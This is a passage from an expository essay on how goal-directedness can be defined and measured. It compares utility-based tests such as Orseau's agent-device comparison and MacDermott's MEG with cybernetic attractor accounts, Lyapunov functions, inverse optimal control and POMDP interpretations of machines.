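One way is to restrict what utility can depend on. If it can depend only on which contract the candidate ends up with and how much money they have, the circular trades count as a loss again. If it can depend only on which square the mouse in the maze reaches, "it wants the corner" implies something about mazes we haven't tried. But this restriction rules out some ordinary goals that concern histories, such as winning a game without cheating, which depends on more than the final score.

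The other way is to allow every utility function but penalize complicated ones. A function that specifies 25 moves, each in one of four directions, takes about 50 bits to write down. If there are four balloons, "it wants the red balloon" takes two bits. If every extra bit halves a description's prior weight, the first has a prior weight of about 2⁻⁵⁰ and the second has 1/4. The complicated function therefore has to predict behavior far better to end up equally probable.

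### Dennett's stances as a calculation

Dennett's account of goals already implies a comparison of this kind. We take what he calls the physical stance when we predict a system's behavior from its composition and the laws of physics. We take the intentional stance when we treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett holds that talk of a system's goals is justified when it helps us predict the system.

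Orseau and colleagues derived a test from this that compares how well device and agent descriptions predict the same moves. The test needs an explicit list of both kinds of description. They tried it on a triangle that moves around a walled grid with four colored balloons. A device picks its next move based on its last move and the kind of cell in front of it, which gives 24 possible situations and about 10¹⁴ different rules. An agent has one of the four balloons as its goal and usually takes a shortest route to it.

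Each score below is the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the moves under one family of descriptions. Lower scores are better, and a difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent | Better fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
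| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Toward one balloon, then off to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, narrowly |

For the straight path, the odds in favor of an agent are about 940 to 1. The clumsy route to the blue balloon is still classified as an agent's because the balloon is hard to reach and a simple reactive rule would rarely get there. The random path fits neither description, but the test has only two possible answers, and it assigns a 92% probability to a device.

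The path that changes direction has an agent score of 30.3 when the model allows agents to switch goals occasionally. Without switching, the agent score is 92.1 and the device model fits much better. The moves are the same in both cases, so the verdict depends on which agents the observer thought to include. The wall-follower is a similar case, because avoiding walls wasn't among the four goals, even though "it wants to avoid walls" is a natural description of it.

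The choice of complexity penalty also affects whether a system is classified as an agent or a device. If the penalty counts only description length, a device description can include a general program for simulating agents, so any agent can be described as a device by adding a fixed amount to the description's length. Orseau and colleagues therefore suggest penalizing devices for computing time as well. But their setup doesn't penalize agents for the computing time they spend planning, so this change may make nearly everything look like an agent. To compensate, they propose counting each bit of a utility function twice. This correction is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from anything about the observed system.

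### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, keep Dennett's criterion and drop the rival description. They ask how much better we can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a utility function U than by guessing at random. Their measure is maximum-entropy goal-directedness, or MEG:

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log(1/n_D) ) ]

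Here π is the system's actual policy, D is one of its decisions, Pa_D is the information the decision depends on, and n_D is the number of options. The average, E_π, runs over what the system actually does. The predictions come from π′, which we pick from a restricted set. For each average level of U that a policy could achieve, the set contains the most random policy that achieves it, so that π′ assumes nothing about the system except how well it does on U. With a single decision, these policies have the form

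π′(d | s) ∝ exp(β × E[U | d, s])

where the number β stands for competence. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows it approaches the best option every time.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor. The cheese is on the left or the right with equal probability, and the mouse sees it and moves toward it 80% of the time. Let U be +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The best π′ also moves toward the cheese with probability 0.8, so

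e^β / (e^β + e^−β) = 0.8, which gives β = log 2 ≈ 0.69.

The average log probability of its predictions is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. For random guessing, the average is log ½ = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is therefore −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. The maximum grows with the number of decisions, so a higher score on a longer task doesn't mean that the system is more goal-directed.

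A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, with a negative β. The score shows that the cheese matters to the mouse's choices, and MacDermott and colleagues note that we could give it a minus sign for avoidance.

A score of zero means that the assumption "it pursues U" predicts the system's behavior no better than chance. A zero for one U does not show that the system has no goals. A mouse that moves at random scores zero for every U, but a mouse that always turns left also scores zero for cheese, because it finds the cheese half the time. The second mouse scores 0.69 for the goal of being on the left. A zero can also mean that the system has no influence on U. If every policy yields the same expected utility, the set of predictors contains only the random policy, so the score is zero whatever the mouse does.

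When we have no candidate for U, we can search a class of utility functions for the one with the highest score. Shah's problem would return if utility could depend on the system's own actions, because every deterministic policy would then get the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by choosing variables that exclude the actions, such as the mouse's position. They also note that scoring a language model with respect to the text it outputs would not be very insightful.

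Both versions were tested on a 4×10 grid with a cliff along the top edge and a gusty wind. An optimal policy for reaching a single goal square scored 37.8 when measured against its true reward. When the goal was enlarged to three squares, the optimal policy scored only 16.8, because many policies do well on an easy goal, so success is weaker evidence that a policy is pursuing it. The search over utility functions found scores of 32 to 35 for every goal size. The optimal policies all headed for the nearest part of the goal region, so a narrower goal that included only that part predicted their behavior better than their true reward did.

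### What Rajcic and Søgaard's objections hit

Rajcic and Søgaard direct most of their critique at this measure. In one of their examples, a black hole replaces the cheese. The mouse ends up in the black hole whichever way it goes, so moving randomly works as well as any other strategy. They think that whether the mouse counts as pursuing the black hole depends on how we formalize the situation, since its moves do lead to different intermediate states.

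The formula handles the mouse case better than MacDermott and colleagues suggest. They state that systems with no causal influence on U score zero, and one could argue over whether the mouse has any. But their proof uses only the fact that all policies achieve the same expected utility. That is true here if U depends only on whether the mouse falls in, so the score is zero. If U also rewards falling in quickly, the mouse's moves affect U and it can score above zero, as it should.

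The example does show that a zero doesn't prove indifference. The mouse might desperately want black holes or be terrified of them, but it can't show either in this setting. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss one remedy, proposed by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which is to estimate separately what a system can do and then check how fully it uses that ability.

Their point about granularity is harder to answer. We can add a condition to any goal to get a slightly different one, as when winning a tennis match becomes winning it by a certain margin. If both goals are always met together in the situations we test, no measure of behavior can tell them apart. For the same reason, "cheese" and "corner" fit the maze mouse's behavior equally well throughout training.

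MacDermott and colleagues prove a theorem that sharpens the problem. If a system can affect a distant outcome only through an intermediate one, its MEG score for the intermediate outcome is at least as high as its score for the distant one. A mouse that eats cheese only to end its hunger will score at least as high for getting the cheese as for ending the hunger, so the highest score is a poor guide to the final goal. The theorem rules out using MEG to discover what a system ultimately wants, but it doesn't undermine the claim that a given U predicts behavior in a given environment. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which relies on the measure, likewise distinguishes between showing that some objective fits, which a high score does, and showing that the objective is the agent's own, which it does not. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept such measures as tools, provided that people state the assumptions.

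The objection that applies to MEG itself is that it requires a causal diagram without loops. Suppose two mice move at the same time, and each can smell the cheese and see the other's decision. Each decision then depends on the other, which creates a loop. Game theory can handle this by solving for strategies that are each the best response to the other, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. It also requires assumptions about what each mouse knows about the other. For example, a mouse that turns away from the cheese could be bluffing or could just have a poor sense of smell.

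We can remove the loop by letting each mouse react to the other's previous move, or by treating one mouse's policy as a fixed part of the other's environment. In the second case, the score describes a mouse only when it is paired with that partner. Two coupled equations describe the mutual influence without either workaround, as they did for the governor and its engine.

Rajcic and Søgaard also tested whether a network's goal can instead be read from its weights. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks with artificial data. They then gave the raw weights to a linear and a non-linear classifier, but both performed at chance in identifying which task each network had learned. They conclude that goals aren't directly encoded in the weights, because too many different sets of weights achieve the same goal.

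This is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. Sorting points into two groups is hardly a goal in the sense of an outcome that a system brings about across varied circumstances. The classifiers were also given only the networks' weights, when running a network on a few examples from each task would probably have revealed which task it had learned. Arghal and colleagues instead looked at activations in a language model moving across a grid, and could decode a rough map that included the goal's position, along with several of the model's planned moves. The failed experiment therefore counts against reading goals from raw weights with a simple classifier. MEG doesn't depend on that method because it uses only behavior.

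Some systems may still contain nothing that corresponds to the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard cite a study of real mice by Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues, who found neurons that track how far the animal has progressed through a task. An animal guided by such a signal could reach many different outcomes without representing any of them.

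## Goals as attractors

The idea that a goal could be an attractor grew out of work on anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War. A shell takes many seconds to reach a plane, so a gunner has to aim where the plane will be. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict this position from tracking data. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the device wasn't a success, but it led Wiener to think of purpose as negative feedback, in which a system acts to reduce the gap between its current state and a target state.

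Wiener and Bigelow published this account with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth in *Behavior, purpose and teleology* (1943). They examined an object only through its inputs (outside events that modify it) and its outputs (changes it makes in its surroundings), so the same terms covered animals and machines. A torpedo that homes in on a ship keeps receiving information about the ship's position and corrects its course. A frog that strikes at a fly also has a purpose, but it gets no information about the fly once the strike has begun, so feedback doesn't guide the strike. Feedback also resolved an old puzzle about how a future goal can affect the present, since the torpedo responds to the current gap between its course and the ship's position. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, another early text in the field, adds that such a loop carries information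 and that "considerations of energy were immaterial".

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described goals in terms of states. An organism survives only while certain quantities, its essential variables, stay within limits. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness* gives the example of human body temperature, which must stay between roughly 35 and 40°C. Ashby also built the homeostat, a machine made of four linked electrical units. Whenever a unit's reading left the permitted range, a switch changed that unit's settings at random. Each change altered the machine's rule of motion, and the switching continued until that rule had an attractor within the limits, where the whole machine settled.

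In a 1950 book on theoretical biology, Gerd Sommerhoff made explicit the role of hypothetical cases in goal-directedness. A gun tracking a plane would have swung left if the plane had turned left, and right if the plane had turned right. In either case the gun would have hit the plane, whereas swinging the other way would have missed. Sommerhoff called this relationship directive correlation, and it is absent when a gun merely happens to point at a plane once.

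### Flint's and Heylighen's definitions

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Alex Flint defined an optimizing system as one that tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger basin of attraction, even when disturbed along the way. The system includes everything involved in the process, so when people build a house, it includes the builders, the bricks and the blueprint. If someone removes a wall at night, the builders replace it in the morning. Flint's term is broader than "optimizer" because it doesn't require an objective that ranks states outside the target set.

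One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent on (x² − 2)². With a step size of 0.05, each step is

x ← x − 0.2x(x² − 2)

Starting from 1, the estimate goes to 1.2, 1.33, 1.39 and on toward 1.414. If someone overwrites it with 0.5 halfway through, the program still converges on 1.414, which is unusual for software. But if they overwrite it with −1, it converges on −1.414, so the basin has an edge at zero.

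Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, defines a goal as a far-from-equilibrium attractor. A cup of coffee at room temperature is at equilibrium with its surroundings, while a body that stays at 37°C in a cold room is far from equilibrium and has to keep burning food. A Principia Cybernetica Web entry that Heylighen co-wrote distinguishes a stable system, which returns to its resting state without doing any work, from a goal-directed system, which must intervene to maintain a state that wouldn't otherwise be an equilibrium.

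Both definitions cover the two traditional signs of goal-directedness, plasticity and persistence. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau cites the philosopher Ernest Nagel's definitions of these signs. Behavior is plastic if it can reach the goal by different paths or from different starting positions, and persistent if it adjusts, within limits, to events that threaten the goal. In Flint's account, plasticity corresponds to the width of the basin, and persistence corresponds to robustness, which is the number and size of the disturbances the system can absorb. Heylighen derives plasticity, persistence and equifinality (different starting states leading to the same end) from the attractor.

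These signs are not fully independent. A disturbance moves the system to another state, and if that state is still in the basin, the system will by definition reach the target. Flint's clause about disturbances therefore adds nothing when a disturbance changes only the state.

### The marble in the bowl

A marble in a bowl is plastic, because it rolls to the bottom from any side, and persistent, because it returns there after a push. Flint accepts it as a weak optimizing system, but Nagel didn't want to call it goal-directed because the term would then apply to nearly every process.

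Nagel and others looked for an extra condition that would exclude a marble that rolls back to the middle of a bowl, and Bedau argues that none of the proposed conditions works. Requiring at least two independent variables to govern the system doesn't exclude a pendulum that hangs from a rubber band whose length varies with the temperature, and requiring two independent restoring forces doesn't exclude a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath. Nagel then proposed that the balance between disturbing and restoring forces must depend on how the system is put together, as it does for Watt's governor, which regulates nothing once disconnected from the engine. The marble meets this condition too, because it doesn't return to the middle if the bowl is shattered.

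Heylighen's energy condition excludes the marble and these pendulums but still admits too much. The vortex above a bathtub drain needs a steady flow of water, and it forms again after someone stirs it. A ping-pong ball hovers in the jet of a hair dryer and drifts back to the middle after a nudge. Both are attractors far from equilibrium, and few people would call either goal-directed. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) also requires the system to acquire reliable information about its environment and use it to keep itself viable. This would exclude the vortex, but on the basis of information and control, with the energy condition contributing very little.

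It's also unclear whether energy belongs in a dynamical definition at all. Suppose it is 0°C outside and a heater's output is proportional to how far the room is below 20°C. With a heat loss of 0.1 per hour and a heater strength of 0.9 per hour, the room's temperature T follows

dT/dt = −0.1(T − 0) + 0.9(20 − T) = −(T − 18)

so the room settles at 18°C. An unheated, drafty room on an 18°C day can obey exactly the same equation. One room burns fuel and the other doesn't, but nothing in the equation for T reflects this.

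If it gets 10°C colder outside, the unheated room ends up 10°C colder and the heated one only 1°C colder. This suggests disturbing the conditions around a system as well as its state. If someone tilts the bowl, the marble settles in a different place, but a robot assigned to keep it at the original spot would push it back. *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* (Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen, 2021) gives a similar contrast between a leaf, which goes wherever the wind blows, and a sailing boat, which can zigzag against it. The wind powers both, so the difference isn't their source of energy. Goal-directedness under this test is a matter of degree, since a bowl on gimbals also keeps its marble in place when a ship rolls.

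Bedau thinks the missing ingredient is value. An animal could have a marble-and-bowl organ that helps it keep its balance. The marble would roll as before, but it would be part of a goal-directed system because its behavior benefits the animal. This account fits many biological cases, but it fits the maze mouse badly because the mouse's trips to the corner are reliable and benefit nobody. Value also doesn't help predict where the marble will go, so if prediction is the purpose, treating the marble as a very weak case of goal-directedness does little harm.

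### Where the definitions go wrong

The table applies both definitions to some harder cases.

| System | Flint | Heylighen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thermostat and room | Yes | Yes, while the heater has work to do |
| Homing missile that hits a plane | Yes | Yes |
| Corpse | No, because most arrangements of the same atoms are dead ones | No, because it decays toward equilibrium |
| Language model that repeats one sentence | Only if many different texts lead to that sentence | Unclear |
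| Planner whose target is out of reach | Not for that target | Not for that target |
| Person who changes plans | Not for the abandoned plan | Not for the abandoned plan |

CLEA's *The Origins of Goal-Directedness*, a page by Heylighen's research group, lists thermostats among goal-directed systems. But when it's 20°C outside, a room with its thermostat set to 20°C returns to that temperature without any work. Taken literally, the definition requires work, so it makes the same thermostat goal-directed only when the weather is colder or warmer than the setting. The sensible fix is to ask what the thermostat would do if the weather changed.

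Because the plane moves, the missile has an attractor only if we define the state as its position relative to the plane. The gap then shrinks to zero from many directions, but only while the fuel lasts. Flint allows for such cases by considering a limited period of time. Living things need the same allowance because every organism eventually leaves the states in which it's alive, so strictly speaking those states aren't an attractor either.

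When a language model repeats a sentence, that sentence behaves like a target if the model returns to it from many different texts, even after someone inserts other words. If the model instead repeats whatever sentence it started with, an edit produces a different loop, and there is no common target. Energy use doesn't distinguish the two cases, because the chip uses electricity whether or not the text loops.

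Both definitions are too narrow for the planner. Suppose a robot has the task of getting into a room, finds the door locked and tries the handle until its battery dies. Its states converge on standing outside the door, so standing there looks like its goal. We could say instead that it tends to get closer to the room, but then we need a measure of distance from the room for every state. If this measure never increases along the system's trajectories, it is a Lyapunov function. Some goals, such as making as much money as possible or travelling as fast as possible, have no target set because it is always possible to do better.

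### The choice of state space

The size of a basin depends on how we describe the system. If we add n switches to any system, and they all turn off at the next step, each original starting state corresponds to 2ⁿ new ones. The target set, in which every switch is off, stays the same size. With 20 switches, the basin is about a million times larger relative to the target, but the system is no better at reaching it.

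Flint describes the whole physical system, atoms included, instead of variables that someone has picked. This rules out imaginary switches, though not real ones. It also creates a new problem, because Flint's systems are closed. By Liouville's theorem in classical mechanics, the volume of a set of states in a closed system stays the same as the states evolve. Marbles released all over the bowl end up at the bottom, but friction warms the bowl, and the differences between their starting points remain in the motion of its molecules. To get a small target set, we have to either ignore the molecules or let the heat out, which means the system is no longer closed. Both options are reasonable, but the observer has to choose them.

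Even with a fixed state space, we have to decide which set of states is the target. Flint says that a table of moving billiard balls is not an optimizing system, because moving one ball changes where they all stop. That's true if the target is a particular arrangement. But if the target is "all the balls are still", the table has a broad basin and a small target, because friction brings every ball to rest from almost any start, even after a nudge.

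The rule that the basin must be larger than the target has the same weakness. It correctly excludes a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle but doesn't bring back a drop that has escaped. It also seems to exclude a guard who stops people from touching a chess set but won't put the pieces back if someone moves them. But the guard qualifies if the state includes approaching intruders, because the system then moves from states with an intruder near the board to states without one.

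These problems don't make the definitions useless. Utility functions were too easy to find for the same reason, and the remedy is similar. Researchers can choose the variables before looking at the behavior, prefer simple ones, and test whether the resulting description predicts new cases. Two people who choose different variables can still disagree about how strongly a system optimizes, and a definition based only on basin size probably can't prevent that.

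### Simulated creatures with no energy

Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, dispute the far-from-equilibrium condition on the basis of experiments in Lenia, a simulated grid where each cell holds a number from 0 to 1. At every step, each cell takes a weighted average U of the cells around it, and a fixed rule G converts that average into growth or decay:

Aₜ₊₁ = clip(Aₜ + Δt × G(Uₜ))

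Here A is the grid, Δt is the step size, and "clip" keeps the values between 0 and 1. With certain rules and starting patterns, a blob forms that glides across the grid and keeps its shape. Researchers call these blobs "creatures".

Cool and colleagues blocked out parts of the grid, so nearby cells got no readings from those parts and relied more on their remaining readings. They released four kinds of creature into ten such layouts, facing each of 360 directions, for up to 2,000 steps. Three kinds tended to turn away from the blocked regions or skirt their edges, although no rule was designed to produce avoidance. The fourth died on contact.

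To find out how the turning works, the researchers put a small blocked patch on each creature's body, one point at a time. A patch on the right side made the creature veer left, and vice versa. The points that caused the sharpest turns were next to points where a patch killed or permanently changed the creature. Sharp turns happened only during long recoveries in which the creature's shape became badly distorted.

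Cool and colleagues explain this by the shape of the attractor, which contains the same creature at every position and heading. A strong disturbance pushes the creature close to the edge of the attractor's basin, and it can then recover its normal shape but face a different way, which they call partial equifinality. In these particular creatures, the new heading points away from danger, but it could have been otherwise.

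Lenia has no energy variable, so Heylighen's energy condition excludes its creatures. This is a good objection, and it applies to software generally, since a simulated thermostat burns no fuel either. A defender could reply that a creature keeps its shape only while growth and decay balance, whereas a blank grid stays blank without either, and that this balance is a fair counterpart to an energy flow. But that replaces a condition about energy with one about activity. The experiments don't establish that the creatures have goals, and Cool and colleagues suggest only that the creatures' goal is perhaps to persist. They would put the creatures and the ball in a bowl on one scale, but they leave open how to construct it.

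### Error, and goals that go away

If a goal is whatever state a system ends up in, the system can't fail to reach it. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, point out that a living agent's main goal would then be to die. Heylighen's condition blocks that example, since death leads to equilibrium, but the general problem remains. A thermostat with a faulty sensor might hold a room at 30°C when the dial is set to 20°C, which is a mistake even though the 30°C state is an attractor far from equilibrium.

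The mistake is relative to the target stored in the thermostat's dial, whereas a marble in a bowl stores no target. Flint captures part of this difference with retargetability, which is high if a tiny change to the system gives it a different target but leaves it just as robust. Turning the dial does this, and changing one activation in Mini and colleagues' maze network did too, at least sometimes. But retargetability doesn't prove that the changed part represents the target, since warming the thermostat's sensor can also make a room colder.

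Barandiaran and Rama treat goals as transient attractors, which shape behavior for a while and dissolve once the agent satisfies them. They compare this to a ball that deforms an elastic blanket as it rolls. Behavior counts as goal-directed only if it starts in relation to the goal, adapts to disturbances and obstacles, and ends in a way that fits the outcome. A person who comes across a 50-euro note on a walk wasn't walking in order to get it, but bending down to pick it up is goal-directed. After a success, the agent moves on. After a failure, it adjusts its method, tries another one or gives up in favor of something that serves its wider goals. Blind repetition doesn't count, as when a broken washing machine keeps restarting its program, so a text loop wouldn't count either, however stable it is.

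This account also covers people who change plans. In Barandiaran and Rama's example, a party guest who wants ginger ale tries the refrigerator, the pantry, a store and finally a café. If the café had none either, the guest could settle for iced tea, giving up the goal of ginger ale but keeping the larger goal of having a drink. The risk is that an observer can always invent a larger goal afterward. Barandiaran and Rama require the new goal to be coherent with the old one, but they don't provide a measure of coherence, and they deliberately leave the mathematics of transient attractors for elsewhere.

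The attractor account also allows goals that are out of reach, such as a migrating bird's breeding ground that climate change has ruined. But trajectories approach an attractor by definition, and a robot stopped by a locked door gets no closer to the room behind it. If the room is an attractor, it must be one in some other state space, such as the space of the robot's plans, which keep ending inside the room. The account then relies on a representation of the target.

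Barandiaran and Rama's main case study is a mistake that infants make at 8 to 12 months. An adult hides a toy in place A at least three times, and the infant finds it each time. The adult then hides it in place B while the infant watches. After a delay of a few seconds, the infant reaches for A. In Barandiaran and Rama's account, the goal is the toy, and the habit of reaching for A has become badly coordinated with it. If the goal were simply the state that reaching tends toward, A would be the goal and reaching for it would not be an error. Other experiments support this account and suggest that the habit is specific to one way of acting. Infants don't reliably make the error when they answer by looking, and they do much better when they search standing up instead of sitting down.

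Barandiaran and Rama also require an agent to maintain itself through its own network of habits, which excludes thermostats, missiles and probably every current AI system. This requirement is too narrow for a definition that leaves open what causes goal-directedness. Their conditions on how behavior ends are useful without it, because an experimenter doesn't need to decide whether a robot maintains itself to check whether it stops when it succeeds and changes its method when it fails.

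## Where the two descriptions coincide and where they differ

A marble settling in a bowl keeps losing energy, so we can also describe it as minimizing its energy. Mathematicians have proved that every stable resting point has some quantity that falls as the system approaches it. Control engineers and economists have worked out when a rule of motion is also the best solution to a decision problem. Where their results apply, describing a system as settling at a point and describing it as maximizing something predict the same movements, so an observer needs other evidence to choose between the two descriptions.

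### Functions that fall along every path

The mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov showed that we can prove a system stable without solving its equations. It is enough to find a Lyapunov function V that is lowest at the resting point and falls along every trajectory that starts nearby. Kellett (2015), in *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method*, surveys the converse question, which is whether every stable system has such a function. For systems that settle at a resting point under a rule that doesn't change over time, José Luis Massera gave a recipe:

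V(x) = ∫₀^∞ α(|x(τ)|) dτ

Here x(τ) is where the system will be after time τ, |x| is the distance from the resting point, and α is an increasing function chosen to keep the total finite. As time passes, less of the path lies ahead, so V falls. If dx/dt = −2x and α squares the distance, then V = x²/4.

V looks a lot like a cost. If being away from the resting point has a cost of α per unit of time, V is the system's total future cost. But α is largely our choice, and setting it to the fourth power of the distance would give V = x⁴/8 for the same system. Calculating V this way also requires the system's future path, so we need to know the behavior before we can write down the cost.

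A bigger problem is that lowering a quantity is much easier than lowering it in the best way. Take a system that spirals inward:

dx/dt = −x + 5y, dy/dt = −5x − y

From the point (1, 0), the system moves sideways five times as fast as it moves toward the origin. Its squared distance from the origin, x² + y², always decreases, so it is a Lyapunov function, but an agent that only wanted to reduce this distance would go straight to the origin. The function determines which states the system can't return to, but not which of the many moves that reduce the distance it will make.

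Charles Conley extended the idea to systems that don't settle at a point. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) explains his theorem using a broad definition of a cycle. A state is chain recurrent if the system can return to it with nudges along the way, however small we require the nudges to be. Fixed points and ordinary cycles qualify, and so does much chaotic motion. For any continuous rule on a closed and bounded state space, there is a function V that always falls while the system is outside the chain recurrent set. V is constant on each connected piece of that set and has a different value on each piece. *Notes on Chain Recurrence and Lyapunonv Functions* (2017) has a version for systems that move in discrete steps, and *The random case of Conley's theorem* (Liu, 2007) proves one for systems with noise.

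So almost any system is partly a descent, but how informative this is depends on how much of the state space recurs. Every position of a clock's hand recurs, so V has the same value everywhere and gives no information about the clock.

The link can also fail in the other direction, from utilities to attractors, when several agents interact. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to everyone else's. Milionis and colleagues examine a two-player game with three strategies per player, whose equilibria form a closed loop in the space of all strategy pairs. Roughly speaking, a continuous flow can't squeeze the whole space onto the loop without tearing it, because the loop has a hole and the space doesn't. Therefore, under any continuous, deterministic rule that updates strategies without memory, some starting points never lead to an equilibrium. For some games, the same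 is true of approximate equilibria, where each player's utility is within about 0.09 of what their best response would give, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The theorem does not cover rules with randomness, and some of them reach approximate equilibria. Most games also have a continuous rule that reaches an equilibrium, but the one that Milionis and colleagues construct requires finding an equilibrium first and then moving toward it. To predict where play will end up, we therefore need to know how the players adjust their strategies as well as every player's utility function.

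### Rules that are the best for some cost

Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, started from a policy and looked for the criteria that would make it optimal. A year later, Rudolf Kalman concluded that not every linear rule that stabilizes a linear system is optimal for a meaningful cost. *A Complete Inverse Optimality Study for a Tank-Liquid System* (2024) describes such a cost as the sum of two positive quadratic penalties, one on the state and one on the control. In the rules that do qualify, each control pushes in proportion to how fast it lowers a Lyapunov function, an extra condition that the spiral did not meet.

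A cart on a track shows how a stable rule can fail. Let x be the cart's distance from a mark, v its velocity and u the force of its motor, with the cart's mass set to 1. Under the rule u = −x − v, a cart that starts at rest one meter from the mark overshoots by about 16 centimeters, swings back and settles. The mark is an attractor. Now suppose that the cart minimizes the total of q₁x² + q₂v² + u² over time. For a rule of the form u = −k₁x − k₂v to be optimal, the weights must be

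q₁ = k₁² and q₂ = k₂² − 2k₁

With k₁ = k₂ = 1, q₂ is −1, so the cost would have to decrease as the cart's speed increases, which isn't the kind of cost Kalman had in mind. Stronger braking makes q₂ positive: with k₁ unchanged, k₂ = 1.5 gives q₂ = 0.25.

Discounting future costs can also make the original cart optimal. With a discount rate ρ, the weight on speed becomes q₂ = k₂² + ρk₂ − 2k₁. At ρ = 2, the cart is optimal for q₁ = 7 and q₂ = 1. It moves quickly to the mark and overshoots because the cost of overshooting comes later and so counts for less. Whether this cart counts as an optimizer therefore depends on whether we allow discounting.

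Boldrin and Montrucchio (1986), in *On the indeterminacy of capital accumulation paths*, proved a much more general result for models of economic growth, in which an agent decides each period how much to consume and how much to invest. They showed how to construct, for any twice differentiable rule for the next state, a growth problem whose solution is that rule, if the discount factor δ (the value today of one unit of next period's utility) is small enough.

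A simplified construction shows why. Let the rule be xₜ₊₁ = h(xₜ), and let the utility of going from x to y in one period be

U(x, y) = −½(y − h(x))² − ½Lx² + ½δLy²

where L is a positive constant. When we add up the discounted utilities, the last term of each period cancels the middle term of the next. Only a starting value that the agent can't change is left, along with a penalty for every departure from h, so the agent follows h exactly.

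So far this is hardly better than a utility function that rewards a system for whatever it does. The result is informative because it also requires U to be concave, meaning that the agent has diminishing returns. Take h(x) = 4x(1 − x) on the numbers from 0 to 1, a standard example of chaos, in which tiny differences between starting points soon become large. With L = 9 and δ = 0.04, U is concave in this case, so chaotic behavior can be optimal for an agent with ordinary-looking preferences. But the agent has to be extremely impatient. Later work proved that the discount factor can't exceed e^(−κ), where κ measures how chaotic the rule is. For this rule κ is log 2, so the agent values the next period at no more than half of this one. Such steep discounting is believable if a period lasts a generation, but would be very odd if it lasts a second.

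"Every rule is optimal for something" is therefore a fair summary only if we state the conditions each time. Some stable rules aren't optimal for any objective under Kalman's conditions. All smooth rules are optimal for some objective under Boldrin and Montrucchio's, but we can still learn something about the agent's patience from the rule.

### Reading a machine as a decision maker

In these problems the agent can see the whole state. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, consider agents without full access to the state. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem with a hidden state that the agent can influence but observes only through noisy signals.

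Biehl and Virgo start with a machine whose internal state changes with each input and determines its output. To read it as a decision maker, we assign each internal state a belief, meaning a set of probabilities for the hidden states of the environment. This reading must meet two conditions. Whenever an input changes the internal state, the new belief must follow from the old belief and the input by Bayes' rule. The machine's output must also always be the optimal action for its current belief.

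Their example is a machine whose internal state is a single number m between 0 and 1. If m is 0, input 1 moves it to 0.25 and input 2 moves it to 2/3. The machine outputs action 1 when m is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. Its formulas are enough to run it, without any reference to beliefs. But if we interpret m as the probability that a hidden switch is in position 1, then 0.25 and 2/3 are exactly what Bayes' rule gives, and the outputs solve a decision problem already known from control theory. Here the two descriptions agree completely, including on what the internal state does.

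The hidden switch doesn't have to exist. Biehl and Virgo only check whether the machine's beliefs are consistent with one another and with its actions, so a machine can qualify even if its beliefs about the world are false and its actions turn out badly. The strict requirement is that the machine follow Bayes' rule exactly. This excludes any machine that only approximates the rule, which probably includes every large neural network if we take the whole network as the machine.

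*Formalising the intentional stance 1* and its technical companion, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), consider only outward behavior, not internal state. They combine a goal and an imagined environment into one object and prove that the policies that are uniquely optimal for some such object are exactly the deterministic ones. The proof uses a construction similar to Shah's, in which the agent believes that any departure from its actual behavior would permanently ruin its chances of achieving its goal. The researchers see the theorem as a challenge for anyone who hopes to recognize agents by a special feature of their behavior.

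A puzzle in the first of these articles shows that behavior also reveals goals and beliefs only in combination. An agent wants to succeed at least once. Its first move either succeeds, with probability 0.9, and puts it in place X, or fails and puts it in place Y, and the agent can't tell which has happened. Action A would bring another success in X, and action B would bring a first success in Y. The agent should choose B, because it has nothing left to gain in X. An observer who assumed that it wanted as many successes as possible would conclude that it believed it was in Y, a belief that would be wrong nine times out of ten.

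Even the restriction to deterministic policies assumes that the agent has enough memory. For example, a driver may need the second of two identical exits but be unable to remember whether they have passed the first. Any deterministic policy makes them turn off at the first exit or not at all, so the best policy is to decide at random at each exit whether to turn off.

### The free energy principle

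The neuroscientist Karl Friston has proposed a much broader bridge. The surprisal of an observation o is −log p(o), which is high when the observation is improbable. For a human body, an internal temperature of 37°C has low surprisal and 20°C has very high surprisal. Variational free energy adds a second term:

F = −log p(o) + D

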